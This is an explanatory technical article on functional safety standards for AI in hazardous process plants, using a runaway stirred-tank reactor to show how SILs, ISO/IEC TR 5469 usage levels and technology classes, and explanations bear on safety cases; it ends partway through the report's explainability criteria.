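# Functional safety requirements for explainable AI in safety-critical plants, and the role of explanations in safety cases

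## What are functional safety, a safety case and an explanation in a hazardous plant?

Functional safety is the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on a control or protection system responding correctly to its inputs. An example is a device that measures the pressure in a vessel and shuts a feed valve when the reading climbs too high. A vessel wall thick enough for any pressure the contents can produce also makes the plant safer, but it is not part of functional safety because it does not respond to inputs. Shutting the valve is a safety function, which is a defined action that brings the plant to a safe state, or keeps it in one, when a particular hazard arises. Chemical works, refineries, power stations and nuclear sites all rely on safety functions, and the companies that run them have to show an assessor how reliable those functions are. This is harder with learned models, whose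 behaviour comes from data and not from a written specification, because nobody can tell from inspecting such a model why it behaves as it does.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the functional safety standards that most of industry uses. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. The first part of IEC 61511, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), covers chemicals, oil and gas, pharmaceuticals, food, paper and non-nuclear power generation; nuclear stations have their own standards. The IEC issued a new set of the IEC 61511 standards in June 2026, IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), and a third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The definitions and numbers in common use still come from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508.

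### A reactor that can run away

The running example is a stirred-tank reactor. The crew puts one reactant in the vessel, heats it to 80 °C and then feeds in a second reactant at a steady rate while a stirrer mixes the two. The reaction is exothermic (it gives off heat), and water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. If the cooling stops, the mixture gets hotter, reacts faster and gives off heat faster still, which chemists call a runaway.

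Whether a runaway is dangerous depends on the chemistry. Berufsgenossenschaft Rohstoffe und chemische Industrie's *Anlagensicherheit* (2024), a guide from the accident insurer of the German chemical industry, works through several versions of such a reactor. It compares how far the mixture would heat itself if no heat escaped (the adiabatic temperature rise) with the temperature above which the product decomposes and gives off more gas than the vessel can take. In the mildest version, the mixture starts at 80 °C and can heat itself by at most 75 degrees, to 155 °C. This is below the 180 °C limit, so the vessel holds even if the cooling fails, and the guide requires no extra protection.

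In the most severe version, the rise is 225 degrees and the limit is only 120 °C. The same loss of cooling could take the mixture towards 305 °C, and the vessel may fail and release its contents. For this case, the guide proposes a temperature measurement, with redundant equipment, that cuts off the feed at a maximum value so that no more reactant enters the vessel. An intermediate version, with a solvent in the vessel, becomes dangerous only if two independent faults coincide, for instance if half the solvent is missing and the cooling is lost, and a single interlock is enough. The most severe version is the running example.

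### Layers of protection

A process plant has several layers of protection against accidents such as a runaway reaction. Each layer should stop or soften an accident if the layers before it have failed. The process itself can be one of these layers, and IEC 61511 states that an inherently safe design is the best route to safety in most situations. For the severe reactor, the German insurer mentions a continuous flow process with solvent, which would raise the decomposition limit and reduce the self-heating. If the owner keeps the stirred tank, the plant has to rely on other layers.

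The basic process control system comes next and holds the temperature at 80 °C by adjusting the cooling water and the feed. *Control systems*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also lists logging the plant's state, informing operators and giving them controls among the functions of such a system. If the temperature still leaves its normal range, an alarm sounds, and an operator is supposed to recognise the problem and stop the feed by hand.

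The safety instrumented system backs up the operator. It consists of the sensors, logic and final elements (here the feed valves) that carry out safety functions automatically. Engineers call its intervention a trip. The owner keeps this equipment separate from ordinary process control so that the trip still works if the control system crashes. If the two systems share a component, the German insurer wants it to meet the safety system's stricter rules. The insurer also forbids designs in which acknowledging the alarm automatically restarts the plant.

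Pressure relief is a mechanical layer of protection. A valve or bursting disc opens at a set pressure and releases the contents, preferably into a catch tank. Honeywell (2017), in training slides on IEC 61511, places mechanical protection among the preventive layers, with damage-limiting equipment, plant emergency response and community emergency response in the layers further out. Relief could protect the severe reactor too, but the decomposition gas comes off so fast that the owner would first need a separate design study. The calculation for the example therefore includes no risk reduction from relief.

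Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* gives four conditions that a layer must meet to receive credit: it addresses one particular hazardous event, it is independent of the other layers, it can be counted on to work, and people can check it regularly. Independence is the condition that owners can lose without noticing. If the operator's alarm and the automatic trip both use one temperature sensor, a fault in that sensor disables both, so the plant has only one layer even though the drawings show two.

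### Random and systematic failure

Equipment in these layers fails in two different ways. One is random hardware failure, which Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*, quoting IEC 61508, defines as a failure that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. For example, a valve stem corrodes or a relay contact welds shut. Nobody can tell which valve will stick next, but people can estimate how often valves stick from records on a thousand of them. A second valve in series adds protection because the two rarely stick at the same time.

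A systematic failure has a definite cause and recurs whenever the conditions recur. To eliminate it, someone has to change the design, the manufacturing process, the procedure or the documentation; repairing the part does not help. Suppose an engineer copies the trip temperature from the recipe for the mild reactor, so that the feed valves close at 170 °C instead of 100 °C. Redundancy does not protect against this error, because both valves work correctly and will close at the wrong temperature on every demand.

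IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic, because software does not corrode and, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out, a program that fails on a given input will always fail on that input. The chapter argues that one can still estimate a failure rate for software, although some engineers conclude that statistics has no place in judging it. The plant presents inputs to the program more or less at random, so failures also arrive at random. This argument seems right, but the rate holds only for the mix of inputs under which it was measured. A new recipe or raw material may change the rate even if the program stays the same.

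According to Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, IEC 61508 deliberately attaches no probability to systematic failure, a choice that remains controversial among specialists. The standard instead uses a non-numerical grade called systematic capability, which expresses how suitable a component is for a safety function of a given strictness. Engineers guard against systematic failure with careful specification, independent review and testing. The German insurer lists a "four-eyes principle" among the requirements of IEC 61511, under which at least one person from outside the project takes part in every task essential to plant safety. All of this assumes that a competent second person can understand the design.

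### Safety integrity levels and the reactor's figures

The reliability of a safety function that rarely has to act is usually measured by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average probability that it fails to act when a demand occurs. A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act, such as a loss of cooling. PFD is an average because the probability of failure is lowest just after a test has shown that the equipment works, then rises until the next test. IEC 61508 divides the scale into four safety integrity levels (SIL). For low-demand operation, in which demands come no more than about once a year, the bands are as follows.

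| Level | PFD (average) | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

There is no SIL 0, so a protection that fails more than once in ten demands has no level. The lower bound of SIL 4 is meant to stop anyone from claiming better than one failure in 100,000 demands. For functions that act continuously or often, the standard has a separate table in failures per hour.

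The reactor's figures are illustrative and come from no real plant. Cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The owner and the regulator regard a runaway frequency of 0.00005 a year, once in 20,000 years, as tolerable. A runaway needs the cooling to fail, the operator to miss the alarm or respond too late, and the trip to fail as well, so if the layers are independent the frequencies multiply:

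runaways per year = cooling failures per year × PFD of operator response × PFD of trip

Suppose the owner credits the operator with a PFD of 0.1, meaning that the operator deals with nine out of ten losses of cooling. The trip then faces 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 demands a year and needs a PFD of 0.00005 / 0.01 = 0.005, which is SIL 2. If the assessor refuses the credit, the trip must respond to every loss of cooling, and the PFD it needs is ten times lower, at 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005, which is SIL 3.

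IEC 61508 defines average PFD as unavailability, the share of time in which the equipment is unable to perform its function. This definition suits valves better than software, because a stuck valve is both unavailable and unsuccessful, while a program can be running and still give a wrong answer. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* shows that a program that restarts between widely spaced demands is never unavailable, so its PFD on that definition is zero even if it gives the wrong answer to one demand in fifty. For software, the useful quantity is therefore the probability of a wrong response to a demand, and the uptime record is poor evidence about it.

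### Safety concept and safety case

A trip with a PFD of 0.005 that faces one demand in ten years would fail about once in 2,000 years. No plant will run long enough to measure that rate, so the owner has to argue that the trip achieves it.

The argument starts from a safety concept (*Schutzkonzept* in German practice), which documents a plant's hazards and the measures that together reduce each risk to a tolerable level. A team typically builds it with a hazard and operability study, applying guide words to the process to predict deviations, then identifying their causes and consequences and agreeing on countermeasures. The insurer Berufsgenossenschaft Rohstoffe und chemische Industrie makes the employer responsible for the concept and requires regular checks on it throughout the plant's life. According to the insurer, proving a plant safe takes several separate proofs, because the legal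 requirements are too varied for the single document that people often want.

For the reactor, the safety concept would record that loss of cooling can cause a runaway and that an alarm with operator response and a SIL 2 trip protect against it. Such a record can be complete without giving a sceptic any reason to believe that the operator will respond nine times in ten.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that engineers should develop the case from the start of design and maintain it until decommissioning. Although their subject is frontier AI, they draw on older industries to warn of "paper safety", in which writing the case becomes a bureaucratic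 exercise that confirms what everybody had already decided.

Safety cases grow long, and many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2021) defines the symbols. A claim (called a "goal" in the notation) is a statement that is true or false, such as "the risk of runaway after loss of cooling is tolerable". A strategy describes the reasoning from that claim to smaller ones, here an argument over each layer of protection in turn. Context states the conditions under which the claim holds, here the recipe, the vessel and a cooling failure rate of 0.1 a year. Evidence (a "solution" in the notation) goes at the bottom of the diagram, for example the trip's test records or the results of timed operator drills. The author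 can also mark assumptions, such as the independence of the reactor's alarm and trip.

The diagram shows a reader where to challenge the argument, though SCSC states that it proves nothing by itself. For example, an assessor who doubts the 0.1 for the operator can find the claim that depends on it and check what supports that claim.

### The learned model

The reactor in this example also has an AI model that estimates the probability of a runaway within the next few minutes. It uses signals that the plant already records, such as vessel and jacket temperatures, feed rate, stirrer speed, motor current and pressure. Engineers have trained it on past and simulated batches. The model, like the frequencies, is an illustration, but *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) lists comparable uses: predicting chattering alarms and diagnosing plant health in chemical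 works, and detecting anomalies in nuclear stations.

An AI model is attractive because it could give early warning of a hazard. In the German insurer's example, the reaction nearly stops below about 60 °C, but the feed continues and unreacted material builds up in the vessel. When the reaction picks up again, it releases the stored heat all at once. A high-temperature trip does nothing during the cold phase, so the insurer's remedy is another fixed trip, on low temperature. A model that combines feed, temperature and heat removal might detect this build-up and other combinations for which nobody has written a rule. The owner could show the model's warning to the operator or let the model close the feed valve directly. The usage levels and technology classes in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 grade such choices.

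A trained model that no longer changes is software, and its mistakes are systematic, so the same signals produce the same wrong estimate every time. The cause is usually in the data, though, and reviewing the program code would not reveal it. The text of ISO/IEC TR 5469, available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that a model will be wrong if its training data leaves out important cases, and that training can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. The reactor, with a tolerable frequency of one runaway in 20,000 years, has probably had none to supply training data, so the model has to learn about runaways from simulations, small-scale experiments or accidents at other plants.

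In conventional software, an engineer can trace through the code to find how and why it reached a decision. The technical report contrasts this with models such as neural networks, whose learned parameters are often too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify. Much of the defence against systematic failure depends on a second person checking the work, but that person cannot read these parameters as they would read code. Explanations are one attempt to give reviewers something they can examine.

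### Explainability, transparency and their audiences

The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes explainability from transparency, using definitions from the terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989. Explainability is the ability of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. Transparency means that appropriate information about the system's internal processes is available to those concerned, although people often use the word for anything that makes a model less opaque.

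A model can have transparency without much explainability, or the reverse. If the supplier of the runaway model hands over every parameter, the training data and the source code, the model is about as transparent as a model can be, but an operator facing an alarm still doesn't know why it sounded. If the supplier instead keeps all of that secret but adds a line to each warning stating that the estimate rose because the feed continued while the jacket was removing less heat, the model has some explainability and little transparency. This is technically possible because some explanation methods work from outside the model, by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes.

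The line about the jacket could also be false. The technical report notes that a system's account of its decisions may be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. The degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the model's output is usually called faithfulness. An operator cannot judge faithfulness by how sensible an explanation sounds. If the model responded to a drifting pressure sensor, a plausible sentence about heat removal sends the operator to the wrong instrument.

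Whether an explanation is understandable depends on who reads it, so the technical report lets the intended recipient vary with the context. The reactor model's explanations have several kinds of reader. The operator has a few minutes to decide whether to stop the feed. A process engineer has days, and wants to compare the model's reasons with what chemistry and heat balances predict. The developer uses explanations for debugging, for example to discover that the model relies on the batch number or the time of day. The independent assessor has to decide whether the safety case holds, and so cares more about the model's behaviour over its whole range of use than about any one warning.

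The fifth is the accident investigator. According to the technical report, explanations can help here too, if someone recorded the input data and can reproduce it. For the reactor, that means storing the signals exactly as the model received them, and the version of the model that was running, before anyone knows they will matter.

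## Where do functional safety standards allow AI?

The standards in force for process plants do not ban AI, but they give plant owners almost no way to show that a learned model is good enough for a safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, classifies uses of AI by how close they come to the safety function and how well engineers can check them. The third edition of IEC 61508, which is close to publication, adopts part of this classification.

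### What the 2010 edition presumes

IEC 61508 assesses software largely by how it was developed. It assigns no probability to systematic failure, so a developer who meets all of its requirements can claim the target PFD. The draft of the new Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps this principle. The software requirements include long tables of development techniques, and in IEC's *EN 61508-3:2010* (2010) the choice among them depends on the systematic capability the software needs. A developer who cannot apply a technique has to justify an alternative, however well the software performs in trials.

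Many of the techniques presume a specification. The reactor's conventional trip is specified to close the feed valves when the temperature reaches 100 °C, so a reviewer can check which requirement each part of the program serves. For a learned model, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of the technical report, the engineers' choice of training data and loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) takes the place of the specification. The owner wants a warning when a runaway is imminent, but that goal does not define which combinations of feed rate, temperature and heat removal should produce one.

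How serious this is depends on the task. In the technical report's road traffic example, the requirement to "detect all pedestrians" leaves open whether a person in a wheelchair counts. The report also mentions existing standards for person-detecting sensors, which break the task into measurable requirements, such as a number of pixels that must return a value within a set tolerance. Engineers can test AI against such a requirement as they would any other software. A model that only estimates how much heat the jacket removes could have a similar specification, because a heat balance gives the right answer to within a known error. A model that estimates the probability of a runaway could not have one, because nobody has an independent source of correct probabilities to check it against.

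The 2010 edition also assumes that engineers can trace each hazard to the part of the design that deals with it. In conventional software, engineers design these parts not to interfere with each other, then test each one separately. Suppose the reactor's engineers find that the model handles stirrer failure badly and add simulated stirrer failures to the training data. They cannot identify the part of the model that now deals with stirrer failure, and the new data may have changed how the model responds to a loss of cooling.

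Code review faces a similar obstacle. The technical report assesses each technique in the tables of the 2010 software part, and many also work for AI software, including error-detecting codes, fixed memory allocation and a guaranteed maximum cycle time. Coding standards suit the libraries that execute a model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. The tools are also mixed, since developers often train a model with uncertified off-the-shelf software such as TensorFlow and then convert it to run on a certified engine. An assessor can therefore use existing methods to examine nearly everything except the learned parameters, which determine whether the reactor trips.

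The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, concludes that developers will have to fill this gap with alternative safety arguments. Its working group found no generally agreed norms of good practice for AI. In Britain, a developer without a suitable standard can argue from first principles. The group recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is real, which is the case for a runaway.

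### What the standards in force state about AI

The software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of techniques for software architecture. The standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. It gives the same grades to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running.

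The AI entry concerns software that corrects faults in a running system, a much narrower subject than learned models in general, so people who sometimes cite it as a ban on AI from SIL 2 upwards go too far. A developer may also use a technique marked "not recommended" after giving reasons that the assessor accepts. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, both entries are under review, and the one on dynamic reconfiguration could apply to a robot whose model changes its own parameters as it learns. The 2010 edition barely addresses frozen models such as the reactor's.

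IEC 61511 adds little on AI. The set of standards that the IEC issued in 2026 still contains the 2016 text of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment. Under this text, plant engineers can write trip logic in restricted languages, such as function blocks, but anyone who needs a general-purpose programming language must follow the software part of IEC 61508. A developer who uses machine learning for trip logic must therefore meet that part's 2010 requirements.

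Two rules in IEC 61511 affect AI outside the trip system. If the owner has not built the basic process control system to IEC 61511, the owner may claim no more than a tenfold risk reduction for a protection layer within it. The owner also may not assume that such a control system fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times per hour, or about 0.09 times a year. Both rules apply whatever the software is, so good trial results for a learned model in the control system do not justify a better figure.

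Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect AI to be used in safety instrumented functions only in rare cases. They say this would require extra work, including analysing the risks the AI introduces, preparing data, training the model, testing it, and monitoring it in service. Existing functional safety standards do not cover these phases, and they leave open which belong in IEC 61508 and which in IEC 61511. They consider AI easier to use for tasks around the safety function, such as comparing a new hazard analysis with past ones or sorting failure records.

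### Usage levels and technology classes

As a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes methods but imposes no requirements, so nobody can certify the reactor as conforming to it. Myklebust and colleagues still expect certification bodies to ask for it in practice. The report covers AI used in safety functions and in their development, but gives no method for AI used to help make the process inherently safer or to inform end users.

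The scheme sorts AI along two axes. The usage level, from A1 to D, depends on what the AI does for the safety function. The technology class, from I to III, depends on whether engineers have methods for establishing the properties that the use requires. A component is in class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is in class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is in class III if they cannot identify such requirements and methods. The Bureau of Indian Standards text combines the two axes in a table, condensed here with its footnotes on learning.

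| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions possible | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions (for example diagnostics) | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
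| B1 | Only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| B2 | Only in development, where the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
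| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of behaviour | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Possible |

Usage levels are separate from safety integrity levels (SILs). An A1 function may need SIL 1 or SIL 3, depending on the hazard, and using AI does not change how reliable the function has to be. The table has the same wording for class II at every level from A1 to C, so it does not specify how much more evidence a trip function needs than an advisory one.

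Developers classify each component of a product separately. The libraries that run a neural network can be class I while the network itself is class II or III. The class also depends on how the parameters were set. If an engineer sets the coefficients of a simple formula by hand, the formula is class I. It can still be class I if the coefficients came from data, provided that engineers have analysed and verified them. If the reactor's engineers fit a heat balance with three coefficients to old batches and check each coefficient against the chemistry, they could probably defend class I. A neural network with many thousands of parameters, fitted to the same batches, would be class II at best.

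The boundary between class II and class III is the weakest part of the scheme. A class II model may be used in a trip if it meets additional requirements, while a class III model has no accepted route into one. Yet the difference depends on whether suitable methods exist for this model in this use, and the technical report contains no test for that. In practice, the developer will argue for class II and the assessor will decide whether to accept the argument. The classification can also change as methods improve, since the table is based on knowledge from 2024.

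### Why learning stops at level C

The footnotes to the table allow learning only during development for levels A1 to C, so engineers train the model and freeze it before putting it into service. Only level D allows the model to keep learning in the plant.

The reason is that test results apply to the model that was tested. If the reactor model adjusted itself after each batch, within a year it would differ from the one in the safety case, and the introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that such continuous improvement undermines verification. A later clause is less strict and calls only for very careful consideration before anyone uses self-adapting systems at levels A to C. An owner who wants to avoid objections during assessment would do better to follow the footnotes, which do not rule out retraining offline with new data, although the owner would then need to reassess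 the changed model.

### From properties to acceptance criteria

A developer cannot show compliance for a class II component by following IEC 61508 alone. The technical report proposes the three-stage realization principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from data and human expertise (training is part of this stage), and processing to produce outputs. The developer uses them to identify what could make the AI unsafe, not to schedule the project.

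At each stage, the developer chooses the properties the system should have, relates them to more specific topics, and selects methods that address those topics. The methods provide acceptance criteria, such as a limit on the estimated uncertainty of an output. An overall argument must then connect these criteria to the risk that the owner may tolerate. The technical report suggests using an assurance case, which is a broader term for the kind of argument found in a safety case.

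For the reactor, a desirable property of the data is that it covers every hazardous scenario in the plant's hazard analysis. The topic might be cooling failures. The developer could list the ways cooling can fail, such as a stopped pump, a blocked jacket or warm supply water, and simulate each one at several feed rates and fill levels. The acceptance criterion might be that the training data and the test data each include every combination on the list. The guidance on such data in the Bureau of Indian Standards text includes checking whether the test cases include all reasonable variations of each hazardous situation, whether they are numerous and diverse enough, and whether the model's results stay stable under small changes that a person would consider irrelevant.

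At the training stage, the developer might want a model that has learned the chemistry instead of memorising batches. One method is to have a separate team hold back the test batches. At the output stage, the property could be a warning early enough to act on, with an illustrative criterion of "at least five minutes before the temperature reaches 100 °C in every simulated loss of cooling". The criterion would still have to fit the overall risk target. Timely warnings in 50 out of 50 simulated failures would meet it, but would not be enough to show a PFD of 0.005, which allows one failure in 200 demands.

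The principle gives developers a sensible order of work, but it doesn't specify how many simulated failures are enough for SIL 2 or how realistic the simulator has to be. These are the hardest decisions, so two competent developers could follow the same steps and arrive at quite different criteria.

### Four versions of the reactor model

#### The model trips the reactor

A model that replaces the temperature trip and closes the feed valves on its own is at level A1, because it is part of the safety system and makes an automated decision. Based on the reactor's figures, the whole trip needs a PFD of 0.005. A class III model cannot be used, and a class II model must meet additional requirements that the assessor accepts.

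The owner might instead keep a conventional trip that achieves 0.005 by itself and let the model close the same valves earlier. Under a note to the definition of level C in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, that level can include AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. This second design could therefore be level C, even though the model operates a valve. The argument works only if the model can close the valves but cannot hold them open or delay the conventional trip. An assessor could reasonably insist on A1 if both trips run in the same logic unit.

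#### The model diagnoses the sensors

A model that checks the trip system's temperature sensors for faults is the technical report's standard case of level A2, because it runs inside the safety system but does not make the trip decision. The report notes that the evaluation may change depending on how much the safety function relies on the diagnosis, and a small calculation with invented failure rates shows why.

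Suppose the trip has a single sensor that fails dangerously 0.02 times a year, and a technician tests it once a year. A failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the sensor contributes 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the PFD. This alone is twice the PFD allowed for the whole trip. If the model finds nine out of ten failures immediately and the crew repairs them promptly, the contribution drops to 0.001, but the trip then depends on the model to meet its target. With a better sensor that fails dangerously 0.002 times a year, the contribution is 0.001 even without the model, so the model adds margin but isn't needed to meet the target.

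The level also depends on what happens after a diagnosis. If the technician receives a message, A2 fits. If the trip system automatically ignores any sensor that the model considers faulty, a wrong diagnosis can remove a healthy sensor when it is needed. This is an automated decision within the safety function, so A1 seems more accurate.

#### The model advises the operator

The version that advises the operator is the hardest to classify. The Bureau of Indian Standards text places systems that help a human supervisor at level C or D, and its example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The reactor's model fits this example, because an operator who acts on an early warning can stop the feed before the trip responds. But the note to level C also refers to AI whose failure is not critical to acceptable risk, and a change in the demand rate can be critical.

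Without the model, the operator misses one cooling failure in ten, and the trip receives 0.01 demands a year. Suppose that with the model's warnings the operator misses only one in twenty, which reduces the demands to 0.005 a year. If the owner leaves the trip at a PFD of 0.005, a runaway happens 0.000025 times a year, half the tolerable frequency. If the model then stops working and the operator again misses one in ten, the frequency rises only to the tolerable level.

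Now suppose the owner takes credit for the improvement. With 0.005 demands a year, the trip needs a PFD of only 0.00005 / 0.005 = 0.01, which is in the SIL 1 band. The owner installs a cheaper trip, and the plant is then tolerably safe only while the model works. The software and the screen have not changed, but the model's failure is now critical, so the note to level C no longer applies.

Even if the owner claims no credit for the model, its advice can make operators perform worse. If a crew comes to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, and so misses three losses of cooling in ten, there are 0.03 demands a year on the trip and a runaway happens 0.00015 times a year, three times the tolerable frequency. The owner's calculation would not show this increase because it leaves out the model. The technical report gives a comparable example from driving, in which a person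 who cannot see black ice takes control from an automated car because they do not understand why it is driving cautiously.

There is also an argument for a stricter level than C. The owner has credited the operator's response as a protection layer, and IEC 61508 counts measures other than electronic systems towards functional safety. If the model replaces the ordinary alarm on which that response depends, its role is much like that of a diagnostic at level A2. The wording of the usage levels does not settle the question, because it refers to safety functions in electrical and electronic systems, and an operator is not such a system. Level C seems right for a model that supplements the ordinary alarm. If the model replaces the alarm, an assessor would do better to ask for the evidence expected at A2, even if the model is classified as level C.

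#### The model optimises production

The fourth version is an optimiser that adjusts the feed and cooling to make more product per day, with a separate trip that has its own sensors, logic and valves. It belongs at level C because feeding faster and running the reactor closer to its limits can raise the demand rate on the trip. Level D requires that the AI have no effect on the safety function, through both segregation and control of its behaviour. The separate equipment provides segregation by keeping the optimiser from reaching the trip, but it doesn't control how the optimiser runs the reactor.

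IEC 61511's limit on control systems gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that the optimiser can cause a dangerous overfeed and that the owner has to assume 0.09 such failures a year. Adding 0.1 losses of cooling makes 0.19 events a year. If the operator still catches nine out of ten, there are 0.019 demands a year on the trip. With a PFD of 0.005, a runaway then happens 0.000095 times a year, almost twice the tolerable frequency. The original trip is therefore no longer sufficient, and meeting the tolerable frequency would require a PFD of about 0.0026, which is still SIL 2.

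The choice between C and D also determines whether the optimiser may keep learning in the plant. An optimiser that tries out new settings on a live process is a hazard, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text warns of this arrangement. The owner can make a good case for level D by setting fixed limits on feed and temperature outside the model, so that no permitted combination can cause a demand. Without such limits, the safer classification is C, with a frozen model.

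#### Help with the engineering

Level B covers AI used only while developing a safety function, and none of these versions falls under it. If an engineer has a chatbot write the code for the conventional trip, the result is ordinary software that makes automated decisions, so the use is at level B1. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in a journal of the German accident insurers, points out that this is riskier than it looks. Many checks on safety software examine how it was developed, and the standards call for qualified tools, a condition AI tools do not readily meet.

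### The third edition of IEC 61508

The IEC circulated drafts of the new edition for voting in February 2025. The scope of the draft Part 1 includes "software technology class I" without conditions. It includes class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that will follow the 2024 report, and does not list class III. This would bring the classification scheme, until now only guidance, into the scope of the main standard.

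The draft of Part 3, on software, instead lists classes I, II and III together in its scope and attaches no condition to class II, though a note refers readers to the technical specification for details. Read literally, Part 3 would apply even to class III models, for which no adequate set of methods is known, according to the 2024 report. This is probably an editing slip. In the draft's foreword, the IEC limits the material on using AI to references to outside guidance, and the two parts give different clause numbers for the definitions of the three classes. Part 3 is therefore not a reliable basis for an owner to use a class III model.

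Two other passages could seem to permit more AI than they do. A note in the Part 1 draft allows safety integrity levels to apply to hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. The owner could therefore run an unverifiable model on a computer suitable for a SIL 2 function, but the computer's rating would not extend to the model. Part 3 has an annex called "Data Driven Systems" which, judging by its headings, covers systems that engineers configure through parameters, not machine learning.

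The 2010 edition is almost certainly still in force in December 2026. The IEC registered the final text of Part 2 of the new edition on 29 May and that of Part 3 on 1 June. Voting on Parts 1, 2 and 3 closed on 13 November, and in mid-November the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still listed Part 1 as in development. Some catalogues show earlier publication dates, but these are forecasts. For example, an entry for the IEC draft of Part 3 shows "14-Sep-2026" beside the status "Not Published".

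The summary of the final Part 1 confirms that its scope clarifies the position of AI by software technology class, with reference to external guidance. It does not give the wording, so the treatment of class III remains uncertain until publication. The list of main changes to Part 3 does not mention AI, but it includes new requirements for offline software development tools, which may matter for AI at level B.

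Without TS 22440, class II has no route into the new edition. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, describes requirements for use together with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI used to develop and verify safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a proposal on the British standards body's site, and Part 3 gives examples.

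Genorma's catalogue records that Parts 1 and 2 entered the work programme as new projects in May 2024, but their progress since then is unclear. IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the entry for Part 3, shows that the comment period closed on 10 April 2026 and that the document is still a project. If IEC 61508 is published on time but any part of the specification is late, a developer of a class II trip will have a standard that refers to unfinished requirements.

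### Starting with assistance functions

Owners who do not want to wait can follow the advice of the German accident insurers. Beckers considers a rigorous safety proof for AI difficult at present, because suitable requirements are missing and testing is very complex, and recommends starting with assistance functions. These formally contribute nothing to the required risk reduction, so an owner may use them only in addition to safety functions that are already sufficient. Beckers writes about machinery, where an assistance function could be a camera that recognises a person near a moving part, but the reasoning also applies to a process plant.

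Assistance functions still have to meet conditions, which German test bodies have set out in GS-BAU-70, their principles for certifying these functions on machines and commercial vehicles. The principles require reliability, transparency to the operator about what the function does and how reliable it is, and attention to how people will foreseeably use it. The function must also not create new hazards. The principles were not written for AI and contain no technical requirements specific to it, so Beckers adds that developers should consider how AI in particular fails and make its limits clear, because what people hear about AI in public shapes what they expect from the machine.

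For the reactor, this means keeping the SIL 2 trip and the ordinary temperature alarm, and adding the model's warning. The owner saves no money on the trip but gets earlier warnings and a record of how the model performs on real batches. The condition about new hazards takes the most work to meet, because the crew may assume all is well when the model gives no warning. The owner's figure of one missed cooling failure in ten has to hold in that situation, even for operators who have worked with the model for a year. Timed drills with the model switched off would test part of this, and drills in which it is running but fails to warn would test the rest.

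## What must an explanation contain to meet a safety requirement?

An owner who adds the reactor model's warning as an assistance function has to decide what the operator sees next to it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains general criteria for explanations, and the EU's AI Act will require suppliers of some systems to make their output interpretable. Neither specifies what an explanation of a runaway warning should contain, so the owner has to write that requirement in a form that an assessor can test.

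### The criteria in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The technical report is entirely advisory. Clause 8.3 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text lists points to consider when evaluating how explainable a system is. The information about the system should be sufficient, and the intended recipient should be able to understand it. The results should be correct, complete, reproducible, and adequate for the confidence required.

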